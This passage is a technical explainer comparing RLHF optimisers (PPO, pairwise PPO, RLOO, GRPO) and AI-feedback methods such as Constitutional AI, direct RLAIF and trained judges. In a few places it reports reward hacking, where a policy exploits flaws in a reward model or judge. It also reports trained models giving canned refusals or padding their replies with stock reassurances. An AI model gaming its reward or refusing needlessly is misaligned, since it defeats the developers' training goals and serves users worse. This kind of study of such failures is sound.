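The average also doesn't fully describe a real run, which has finite batches and in which each update changes the answers the policy samples next. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared baselines that gave gradients of equal variance in simple decision problems and still found different learning curves. A baseline that was too low led to "committal" behaviour, in which the policy kept repeating actions it had happened to sample. A higher baseline pushed the policy away from actions it had just sampled, which was sometimes slower but reached the best action. A positive offset that the value model hasn't learned acts as a baseline that is too low. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that this effect may matter more than variance.

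PPO's clip causes another departure from the average. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that errors in the value model can change an advantage's sign, and therefore which side of the clip applies. In the running example, the worse answer's advantage moves from −0.3 to 9.7. PPO would then raise that answer's probability until the ratio reached 1.2, when it should have lowered it until the ratio reached 0.8.

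How much this matters depends on how quickly the value model learns the offsets. PPO benefits from a frozen reward model, which keeps $\delta(x)$ fixed. The value model's target still changes whenever the policy does, as *TPPO* (2026) notes, but that change comes from the answers, not the offset. A developer can also train the value model alone before the first policy update, as Li and colleagues did for 20 batches. However, the value model has to infer each offset from the text of the prompt, even when the prompt is new. Rafailov and colleagues also say that learned value functions for this purpose may be difficult to optimise.

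The theorem is therefore correct, but it describes single updates and doesn't show that PPO ends with a worse policy. A direct test would add known offsets to a reward model and measure how much worse PPO performs, but Wu and colleagues didn't run one. Their experiments compare P3O with PPO as a whole, so any gain could also come from P3O's other large change, updating whole answers instead of tokens.

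### Treating a whole answer as one action

PPO models writing as a sequence of decisions, each of which adds a token. P3O models it as a contextual bandit, a problem with a single decision, in which the policy receives a prompt, picks a complete answer and gets a reward. Wu and colleagues argue that this matches the data, because labellers compare finished answers and the reward model gives each answer one score. PPO needs a value model and advantage estimation to divide that score among tokens, although no labeller judged the tokens individually. Wu and colleagues make an exception for tasks such as mathematics, where people can give partial credit for correct steps.

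The drawback is that P3O doesn't distinguish the good parts of an answer from the bad. If an answer wins because of its clear explanation but includes a wrong date, the update makes the date more likely too. Under PPO, a good value model would lower its prediction when the wrong date appeared, giving those tokens a negative advantage. P3O also merges the KL penalty into the score for the whole answer, whereas PPO applies it token by token. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), from ByteDance, argues that the reward in both P3O and DPO is too sparse to identify the important tokens, and that training needs more samples as a result.

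The pairwise form recovers a little of this credit. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so if two answers open with the same words, those terms cancel in $\log(\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2))$. If one answer reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the other "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the whole update falls on the name of the city. But after the first token that differs, every token in an answer gets the same weight, and long answers usually diverge early.

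PPO's advantage here depends on having a value model that can detect when an answer goes wrong, and many value models can't do this reliably. *VinePPO* (2024) describes value networks as often inaccurate and replaces their estimates with the average reward of several continuations sampled from points within an answer. Li and colleagues used the same kind of sampling to check the value models in PPO runs on mathematics problems. The true chance of success often rose or fell sharply partway through a solution, while the value model's prediction hardly changed. The value models were much better at telling successful answers from failed ones than at locating the step that decided the outcome.

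Part of the reason lies in the training target. When the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, every token in an answer has the same target $R$. With $v_t$ for the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ for the average prediction over the answer, the loss splits into

$$\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(v_t-R)^2\big] = (\bar{v}-R)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t(v_t).$$

The second term is the variance of the predictions, so the loss penalises any variation in them within the answer. If the predictions became the same for every token, every token would have the same advantage, and PPO would assign credit no more finely than P3O does.

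These results suggest that value models learn overall levels, where a prompt's offset would show up, better than token-level detail. That weakens the argument for P3O from invariance but strengthens the argument that PPO's token-level machinery often adds little. However, Li and colleagues also found that token-level detail is useful. When they trained the value model at only three or four well-spaced points in each answer, which reduces the flattening, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an eight-billion-parameter model. All of these runs used right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty, so the gains may not carry over to human preferences.

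Whole-answer updates have another problem that grows with length, because the ratio for an answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) shows that if each token's log-ratio can range from $-L$ to $L$, the ratio for an answer of $T$ tokens can range from $e^{-LT}$ to $e^{LT}$. P3O's answers in Wu and colleagues' question-answering tests averaged about 80 tokens. If every token in an answer of that length becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes 2.2 times as likely. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, V1 stops raising the answer's probability once its tokens are on average 0.23% more likely, whereas PPO lets each token become up to 20% more likely. An answer of 800 tokens would reach V1's limit after a tenth of that change per token, so a single setting of $\epsilon$ can't suit both lengths.

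*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) deals with this by taking the $T$-th root of the ratio. This gives the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, so one clipping range can be used for answers of all lengths. P3O doesn't make this correction. Taking the root does not help assign credit within an answer, and *HISPO* (2026) criticizes the 2025 method for still treating a whole chain of reasoning as a single unit.

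*SPPO* (2026) still treats the whole answer as one action but reintroduces a value model, which takes only the prompt as input and predicts how likely the policy is to solve the problem. This learned baseline replaces P3O's one-sample baseline, but the method is no longer invariant to reward offsets. That matters little for the reasoning tasks SPPO addresses, because a reward for correctness has a fixed scale and no arbitrary offset.

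## Does Pairwise PPO work better than PPO and later optimisers?

Pairwise PPO (P3O) beat PPO by a moderate margin in 2023 experiments by Wu and colleagues, who presented the method in a talk at a NeurIPS workshop that year. Later optimisers have made the comparison with PPO largely outdated, but one of them, RLOO, makes almost the same update as P3O.

### The 2023 experiments

Wu and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a policy with six billion parameters summarised Reddit posts. In the other, policies with one and six billion parameters replied to users in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. In both tasks, a reward model with six billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

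The main baselines were PPO and the online version of DPO. The researchers tried five learning rates, picked the one that worked best for PPO, and used it for the other two methods without further tuning. They doubled PPO's batch size so that every method trained on the same number of answers, although P3O trained on only half as many prompts as PPO. If anything, both choices should have helped PPO.

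A policy can usually earn more reward by moving further from the SFT model, so comparing final rewards would favour whichever method moved furthest. Wu and colleagues therefore measured each policy's average reward and KL distance from the SFT model every 500 gradient steps and plotted reward against distance. The optimiser with the higher curve is better because it earns more reward at the same distance.

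On Reddit summaries, P3O with joint clipping (V2) had the best curve of reward against KL distance. Online DPO learned faster, but its KL distance was 25% larger at the same reward. On the dialogues, the curve for P3O with separate clipping (V1) stayed above PPO's at both model sizes, and V2's stayed above online DPO's. Wu and colleagues put P3O's advantage at 0.1 to 0.3 points of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means people would prefer the better answer about 52% to 57% of the time.

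GPT-4 then compared the methods' answers to the dialogue prompts and chose the more helpful one. The comparison used each method's highest-reward checkpoint, with V2 as the version of P3O. The last row of the table applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the gap in average reward, which gives only a rough prediction.

| | P3O | Online DPO | PPO | SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.302 | −0.298 | −0.613 | −1.195 |
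| KL distance from the SFT model | 9.83 | 12.01 | 7.02 | 0 |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 80 | 89 | 109 | 113 |
| P3O's win rate against it, GPT-4 | | 54.6% | 57.0% | 69.3% |
| P3O's win rate predicted from reward | | 50% | 58% | 71% |

The reward model predicts GPT-4's verdicts on PPO and the SFT model well, but its verdicts on online DPO less well. Online DPO won 49.5% of its comparisons with P3O when the reward model judged them and 45.4% when GPT-4 did. Wu and colleagues suggest that online DPO's larger KL distance harmed its answers in ways the reward model didn't detect, as one would expect from overoptimisation.

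The same concern applies to the comparison with PPO, because P3O's checkpoint had moved 40% further from the SFT model than PPO's. PPO had gained 0.58 points of reward over the SFT model at a distance of 7.02. If its reward had kept rising in proportion to distance, it would have gained about 0.82 at P3O's distance, compared with P3O's 0.89. If reward rises with the square root of distance, PPO would have gained about 0.69. P3O's lead at equal distance would then be between 0.08 and 0.20 points, less than the 0.31 in the table. But the PPO checkpoint used in the comparison was already its best, so more training might not have increased its reward.

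Sampling error is also large relative to these margins. If GPT-4 judged 280 prompts, the number used for the dialogue curves, the 95% confidence interval for Pairwise PPO's win rate against PPO would run from about 51% to 63%, and the interval for its win rate against online DPO would include 50%.

Wu and colleagues took their PPO baseline from a single open-source library, trlx, and tuned only its learning rate. They list reward scaling, advantage normalisation and the value model's starting point among the things that can make PPO unstable. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) notes that commercial assistants such as ChatGPT rely on methods like PPO, yet PPO often does poorly on academic benchmarks. A win over one academic PPO baseline is therefore limited evidence about PPO in general.

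### RLOO makes the same update

RLOO dates from 2019. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied it to RLHF in *Back to Basics* (2024), a few months after P3O appeared. Like Wu and colleagues, they argued for treating the whole answer as one action.

RLOO samples $k$ answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i).$$

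As in P3O, each reward $r_i$ already includes the KL penalty for the whole answer. With two answers, "the average of the others" is just the other answer's reward, so

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_1-r_2)\nabla\log\pi(y_1) + (r_2-r_1)\nabla\log\pi(y_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_1-r_2)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}.$$

This is exactly P3O's pairwise gradient before clipping. RLOO is therefore also unaffected by any offset that the reward model adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt.

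The match extends to larger groups. Putting $r_i$ inside the inner sum turns the bracket into an average of the differences $r_i - r_j$, and collecting the two terms for each pair gives

$$g = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac{1}{2}(r_i-r_j)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi(y_j)}.$$

The RLOO gradient with $k$ answers is thus the pairwise gradient averaged over every pair in the group, such as the six pairs formed by four answers. RLOO therefore provides the extension to more than two answers that Wu and colleagues had left as future work.

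P3O and two-sample RLOO differ only when the policy takes several gradient steps on the same answers, because P3O then reweights the answers and clips the update. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared P3O itself with RLOO or GRPO on a language model. The closest evidence is an ablation in which Wu and colleagues removed the clip from P3O. Clipping raised the reward at a given KL distance, especially early in training, but slightly lowered the final reward. It helped more at higher learning rates, which move the policy further in each step.

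Ahmadian and colleagues found clipping even less useful in PPO. It affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and removing it slightly improved the results. The two findings are compatible because PPO clips individual tokens, whose probabilities change much less than those of whole answers. When updates are small, P3O and two-sample RLOO should behave almost identically.

That makes RLOO's results a useful second test of the idea behind P3O. Ahmadian and colleagues used the same two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in Anthropic's dialogues, with Pythia and Llama models of about seven billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference summaries or, for dialogue, with the replies people had preferred.

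| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Dialogues, Pythia | Dialogues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two answers | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, one answer | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Two-sample RLOO beat PPO on all three, by 7 to 30 points. The largest gap is probably due as much to the PPO run as to RLOO. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 58.6 for two-sample RLOO, so PPO seems to have converged on very short replies. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, PPO's answers averaged 109 tokens and the gap between the methods was much smaller.

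The REINFORCE row is more informative about P3O's reasoning. REINFORCE also treats the answer as one action and has no value model, but it compares each reward with a running average over all prompts. This removes an offset that every prompt shares, but not one that varies from prompt to prompt. Two-sample RLOO removes both, and it scored 3.5 to 9.7 points higher. Wu and colleagues' theory predicts such a gain, but the result doesn't show how much of it comes from removing offsets, because a second answer also reduces noise in the gradient by adjusting for prompts that are truly easy or hard, and RLOO generated twice as many answers per prompt.

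Ahmadian and colleagues also varied how far PPO relied on its value model. Reward fell steadily as they increased that reliance by lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0, so the token-level estimates that P3O discards made PPO worse in these experiments. The experiments used short answers with a single reward at the end, and the researchers didn't study overoptimisation or check GPT-4's verdicts against people's.

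RLOO has since worked on much larger models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces a dataset of human preferences, used RLOO to train Llama 3.3 70B and raised its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. The paper chose RLOO because earlier work with similar data had found it substantially better than PPO and DPO. It didn't run those methods again, so the gain shows that RLOO works at this scale but not how much of the improvement depends on the optimiser.

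### GRPO keeps only which answer won

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, takes a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Subtracting the mean reward in GRPO differs little from what RLOO does, because $r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)$ is RLOO's advantage multiplied by $(k-1)/k$. As Lambert points out, GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward and keeps PPO's clip, but RLOO's advantages would work with that clip too.

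Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because with two answers it removes the size of the gap between their rewards. The mean lies halfway between the rewards, so each reward is $|r_1-r_2|/2$ away from it, and the standard deviation is also $|r_1-r_2|/2$. The better answer therefore always gets an advantage of $+1$ and the worse one $-1$.

Suppose one pair of answers scores 1.2 and 0.2, and another scores 1.21 and 1.20. P3O's update is 100 times stronger for the first pair. Two-sample GRPO gives both pairs the same advantages, although the reward model gives the higher-scoring answer in the second pair only a 50.2% chance of being preferred. A small error in the reward model can reverse such a close result, and GRPO would then train the policy towards the worse answer as strongly as if the gap were large. So for training on human preferences, where scores vary continuously, two-sample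 GRPO discards the size of the score gap, which P3O and RLOO use.

The problem disappears when a program marks each answer right or wrong. The rewards are then 1 or 0, so the gap between two answers is 1 if one wins and 0 if they tie. At the first gradient step, two-sample GRPO then makes the same update as P3O, except that standard GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length.

Larger groups have the same structure when answers are either right or wrong. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO as a contrast over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without clipping, GRPO's gradient is a positively weighted average of the pairwise gradients in DPO. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the strength of the contrast is the standard deviation of the group's rewards,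 $\sqrt{m(G-m)}/G$ for a group of $G$ answers with $m$ correct. It is greatest when half the answers are correct and zero when all are correct or all are incorrect.

### Two answers against sixteen

If GRPO learns from pairs, it may not need large groups. In *It Takes Two* (2025), Wu, Ma and colleagues, who are not the team behind P3O, compared groups of two with groups of sixteen on mathematics problems. They trained three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters for ten passes over about 7,500 problems and tested them on five benchmarks.

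Both versions used 512 answers per batch. The two-answer version used 256 prompts per batch, and the sixteen-answer version used 32. The team kept the total equal because the noise in a batch's gradient depends on the total number of answers as well as the number per prompt. The two-answer version generated 150,000 answers in total, compared with 1.2 million for the sixteen-answer version, and took 21% as long to train. Wu, Ma and colleagues report that it kept 98.1% of the sixteen-answer version's performance.

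That percentage includes the accuracy the models had before training. Averaged over the five training runs and five benchmarks, accuracy was 22.4% before training, 38.3% after training with two answers and 39.4% after training with sixteen. Training with two answers therefore achieved about 94% of the improvement achieved with sixteen, which is a good result for an eighth of the generated answers. But it did worse in 19 of the 25 comparisons, usually by one or two points and at most by 4.9.

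Small groups are particularly weak on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If the chance of a correct answer is $p$, a group of $G$ answers gives no signal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, this probability is 82% with two answers and 19% with sixteen.

*It Takes Two* argues that groups of two answers do no worse than larger groups on hard problems, because several small groups sampled over time offer as many chances of success as one large group. This is true if the total number of answers is equal, but in the main experiment each problem got 20 attempts with small groups and 160 with large ones. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and doesn't improve, it has an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and an 80% chance in 160. In a longer run, the researchers drew new samples to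 replace any group whose answers all agreed, and the two-answer version then overtook the sixteen-answer version in less time.

Other experiments favour larger groups of answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model fluctuated more with groups of two than with groups of four or eight. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on seven-billion-parameter models. Models trained with larger groups learned more from the same number of problems, but the best group size for a given amount of computing power grew with that amount. Two answers therefore look like a reasonable choice when computing power is scarce, but not the best choice in general.

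These results are encouraging but indirect evidence for P3O. They show that learning from pairs can work well when rewards are reliable and binary, but P3O was designed for continuous rewards, which *It Takes Two* leaves to future work.

### ByteDance's pairwise PPO

In April 2025, researchers at ByteDance published *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, which introduced Pairwise-RL. Pairwise-RL's training algorithm is also called pairwise PPO, but it works quite differently from P3O. The paper criticises P3O's sparse rewards, and its own algorithm keeps PPO's token-level updates and value model but changes the reward.

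Before training, the SFT model writes several answers to each prompt, and an ordinary reward model picks the best. This becomes the prompt's fixed anchor, $y^*$. During training, the policy samples one answer, $y$, and a pairwise reward model reads it alongside the anchor and estimates which is better. The reward is the estimated probability that the new answer wins:

$$r(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{yes}\mid \text{is } y \text{ better than } y^*?) + P(\text{no}\mid \text{is } y^* \text{ better than } y?)\big].$$

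Asking in both orders reduces the model's tendency to favour an answer because of its position. If the two answers are identical, the reward is exactly 0.5.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the policy gains little by improving an answer that already beats the anchor easily. Raising the gap between the answer's and the anchor's ordinary reward scores from 1 to 2 increases the win probability from 73% to 88%, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds less than half a percentage point. The ByteDance team credits this flattening with reducing reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model.

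The method also shows that an algorithm can use a value model and still be invariant to offsets. If an ordinary reward model supplied the scores, the win probability would be $\sigma(r_y - r_{y^*})$, and any offset for the prompt would cancel before the reward reached PPO. PPO would then make the same update under any two equivalent reward functions. The anchor doesn't replace the value model, however. Once the policy usually beats the anchor, most answers have rewards above 0.5, and PPO still needs a prediction to identify the answers that did better than expected.

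This creates a difficulty because the reward depends on an anchor that the policy doesn't receive as input. The team got better results when they gave the anchor to the value model. On a smaller model, this raised the reasoning score from 36.8 to 39.5 and the coding score from 15.8 to 18.9, while instruction following fell slightly, from 38.4 to 38.0.

The quality of the anchor mattered too. A single random answer as the anchor gave an overall score of 39.2. The best of 30 answers gave 41.7, but the best of 50 gave only 41.2, probably because the reward model makes more mistakes when it picks the top answer from a large set. Even the worst of five answers made a better anchor than a random one, with a score of 40.1. The researchers attribute this to consistency, since a random answer may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, which makes it harder to beat on some prompts than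 on others.

In the main test, on ByteDance's 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on internal benchmarks, compared with 50.9 for standard PPO. It also did better on six of eight public benchmarks. The largest gains were 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules, and 3.0 on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. It scored 1.5 points lower than PPO on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 0.5 lower on BBH, which has varied reasoning tasks.

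Some of these gains may come from Pairwise-RL's better reward model rather than its new training algorithm. On the team's own preference data, the pairwise reward model agreed with human choices 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the ordinary one. A run with the ordinary reward model and the win-probability reward would have separated the two effects. The paper also doesn't test its criticism of whole-answer updates, because it doesn't compare Pairwise-RL with P3O, RLOO or GRPO.

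The paper's reference for P3O is *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes a different algorithm. That algorithm is also called "P3O", but it trains agents under safety constraints and does not compare pairs of answers. A search for results on P3O will return both.

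## How does RLAIF turn an AI's judgement into a reward?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) can use P3O, RLOO or any other optimiser, because it only changes where the judgements come from. An AI labeller can compare pairs of answers, and a reward model then learns from these comparisons as it would from human ones. The labeller can also score each answer directly while the policy trains, without a reward model.

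### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They also wanted it to avoid the canned refusals that Anthropic's earlier RLHF models often gave to sensitive questions. Those models had learned to give such refusals because crowdworkers preferred them when comparing answers.

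In place of human labels for harm, the team wrote a "constitution" of short principles in plain English. Training uses it in two stages.

The critique and revision stage starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it complies with most harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The training code then adds an instruction to identify what is harmful about the reply, and the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. After a further instruction to rewrite the reply, the model advises against the idea. The code runs this cycle four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers put worked examples in its prompt.

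They did this for 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them and a language model wrote the rest. A pretrained model then learned to imitate the revisions and the helpful model's replies to 135,296 ordinary prompts. This became the SFT model for the next stage. It already tends to give harmless answers, so reinforcement learning has good examples to reinforce from the start.

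The critiques seem to matter less than the rewriting. They improved small models' revisions, but large models revised almost as well without them, and many critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The SFT model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The AI labeller, a pretrained language model, is then given the conversation, one principle for choosing between the answers, and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). One such principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The code takes the labeller's probabilities for (A) and (B) and rescales them to add up to 1. Each comparison uses a principle picked at random from a set of 16, which made the reward model more robust than using the same principle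 throughout.

Anthropic trained one reward model on these 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the procedure is the same as in standard RLHF. Helpfulness and harmlessness therefore share a single score, without the limit on harm that Safe RLHF sets.

People still judged helpfulness, wrote the principles and worked examples, and supplied the labels used to train the original helpful model. But changing the definition of harm no longer required new labels from people. When Bai and colleagues trained the policy for too long, it became harsh with users or padded its replies with stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. A similar change to the BeaverTails guidelines would have meant paying annotators to judge the answers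 again.

### Labelling a pair of answers

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, went further at Google and used AI labels for helpfulness too. They took existing datasets of human comparisons, covering Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, and kept the pairs of answers but replaced the human verdicts. Their main labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose model with no special training as a judge. The procedure has six steps:

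1. **Write the prompt.** It contains instructions, sometimes a few solved examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=".
2. **Ask for reasons (optional).** A request to explain which answer is better temporarily replaces the ending. The code then adds the labeller's explanation to the prompt, restores the ending and asks for the verdict.
3. **Read the probabilities.** The code looks up how likely the labeller is to write "1" or "2" next and rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1.
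4. **Swap the answers.** The labeller judges the same pair again in the opposite order.
5. **Average the two results.**
6. **Train a reward model** on the averaged labels.

Suppose the labeller compares summaries A and B. When A is listed first, it gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 gives A $0.56/0.80 = 0.7$. When B is listed first, "1" and "2" are equally likely, so A gets 0.5. Averaging the two results gives a label of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

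RLAIF swaps the answers because their order affects the verdict. ByteDance's Pairwise-RL also swaps them. PaLM 2 Large favoured the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model, did so for 56% of pairs, and in those pairs it almost always favoured the second. A labeller that gave the first answer 0.9 whatever the order would give answer A 0.9 and then 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The averaged label correctly records no preference, but the reward model learns nothing from the pair about which answer is better.

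A label of 0.6 is a soft label, as opposed to a hard label of 1 or 0. To use it, the Bradley–Terry loss needs only a small change. If $p$ is the label for A and $\Delta = R(A) - R(B)$ is the gap between the reward model's scores, the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[p\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

With a hard label, $p = 1$, this is the usual loss, which keeps falling as the gap widens, so training always pushes the scores further apart. With $p = 0.6$, the loss is lowest at $\Delta = \ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and rises if the gap widens further. The reward model therefore learns how confident the labeller was as well as which answer it chose. Lee and colleagues describe this as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs.

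In Constitutional AI, soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

Reasoning before the verdict upsets this calibration, because the labeller's explanation usually names a winner and the probability that follows is close to 0 or 1. When Bai and colleagues tried reasoning, they therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without the clamp, the policy learned to give more extreme answers. The loss suggests a reason, since it is lowest at a gap of about 4.6 between the two scores for a label of 0.99, but at a gap of 0.41 for a label of 0.6. Under the KL-penalised objective, wider gaps push the best policy further from the reference model. However, the clamp turns nearly every label into 0.4 or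 0.6, so the labels show which answer won but not how clearly.

Averaging over both orders may restore some of that information in Google's version. The average is close to 0 or 1 if two confident verdicts agree, and near 0.5 if they disagree.

For the reinforcement learning stage, Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE with a value model as the baseline and a KL penalty.

### Scoring answers during training

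As training moves the policy away from the answers its reward model learned from, the scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. One remedy is to periodically collect new labels and train a new reward model, as Safe RLHF did, but this takes time.

Direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF) drops the reward model. Each time the policy writes an answer, the AI labeller rates it from 1 to 10. For summaries, the prompt tells the labeller that it is an expert rater, that 1 is "awful" and that 10 is a perfect summary. The code looks up the probability of each possible score, rescales the ten probabilities to add up to 1 and computes the expected score:

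$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x).$$

If the labeller gives a summary a 20% chance of scoring 6, a 50% chance of scoring 7 and a 30% chance of scoring 8, the expected score is $1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1$. The last step rescales this to between −1 and 1. Lee and colleagues don't print the formula, but the simplest choice is a straight line through the two endpoints:

$$r = \frac{2(s-1)}{9} - 1.$$

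This turns 7.1 into about 0.36 and the midpoint, 5.5, into 0. The optimiser then uses $r$ as it would use a reward model's score.

The expected score keeps distinctions that a single whole number would lose. Suppose another summary has a 40% chance of scoring 6, a 50% chance of 7 and a 10% chance of 8. The most likely score for both summaries is 7, but this one's expected score is 6.7 and its reward is about 0.27. If both summaries were simply scored 7, an optimiser that learns from differences between answers would get no signal from them.

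d-RLAIF avoids staleness because the labeller never learned from the policy's early answers, so there is no narrow training set for the policy to leave behind. The labeller can still make mistakes, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

The drawback is that the labeller has to run throughout reinforcement learning. Google's summarisation dataset has about 117,000 training posts, and the policy trained for eight passes over them. At one answer per post in each pass, that is roughly 935,000 ratings. Labelling all 92,000 pairs in the comparison dataset in both orders takes only 184,000 verdicts, although each verdict may also need a written explanation.

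How much this matters depends on the size of the labeller. In ordinary RLAIF the labeller finishes before reinforcement learning begins, so using a large model that explains its verdicts is practical. For d-RLAIF, Lee and colleagues switched to PaLM 2 XS to save computation. Their reward models were the same size and would also have had to score every answer. d-RLAIF therefore probably needed little more computation to run, and saved the work of labelling pairs and training a reward model. Even with the small labeller, human raters preferred d-RLAIF's summaries to those produced using a reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels. A larger labeller, or one that reasons at length, would slow every training step.

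### Judges that reason before they score

More recent systems often accept that drawback. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes judges that output a token probability from those that write a critique. Lambert reprints an early prompt for the critique kind from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It tells the judge to compare the two answers, explain the comparison briefly and then print its verdict in a fixed format. It also tells the judge to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names.

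Telling an AI judge to ignore the order of the answers doesn't guarantee that it will. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Meta's judges to ignore it. The training data has 22,000 pairs of answers, built so that the worse one is known without asking people or another AI judge. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer reaches the wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, a language model first distorted the request and then answered the distorted version, so its answer fits the original request less well.

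The judge writes out its reasoning and picks a winner, and GRPO rewards it for picking correctly. In one version, the judge gets a reward of 1 only if it is right whichever of the two answers is shown first. A judge that always chose the first answer would get no reward under this rule, though it would be right half the time if each order counted separately. Lee and colleagues correct for position after the verdict, while J1 trains the judge to depend less on position. During training, the judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer and check the candidates against it.

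The number of comparisons grows quickly when the policy samples many answers to each prompt. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, which take 240 judgements if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, which takes 16 judgements and prevents the order of the answers from affecting the result. This judge is still trained on pairs. It scores the two answers separately and receives a reward of 1 if the better one gets the higher score. Scores of 9 and 8 get the same reward as scores of 7 and 2, so the judge learns to rank answers, but its scores have no fixed meaning, much as in the Bradley–Terry model.

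*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to teach a judge to reason, without examples of good reasoning to imitate. Its judges were more accurate when they used more computation when judging, either to reason for longer or to make several attempts. Developers can therefore choose how much computation to use for each reward.

### Splitting a judgement into a checklist

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 has to decide for itself what matters. A rubric lists specific things that a good answer to a particular prompt should do, and the judge checks them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, tested this on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 items for each question from a reference answer, and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller model,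 GPT-4o-mini, then used the rubric to judge the policy's answers.

In one version, the judge marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether they can also take ibuprofen. A short rubric might look like this, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used:

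| Item | Type | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Mentions another painkiller to ask about | Optional | 0.3 | No |
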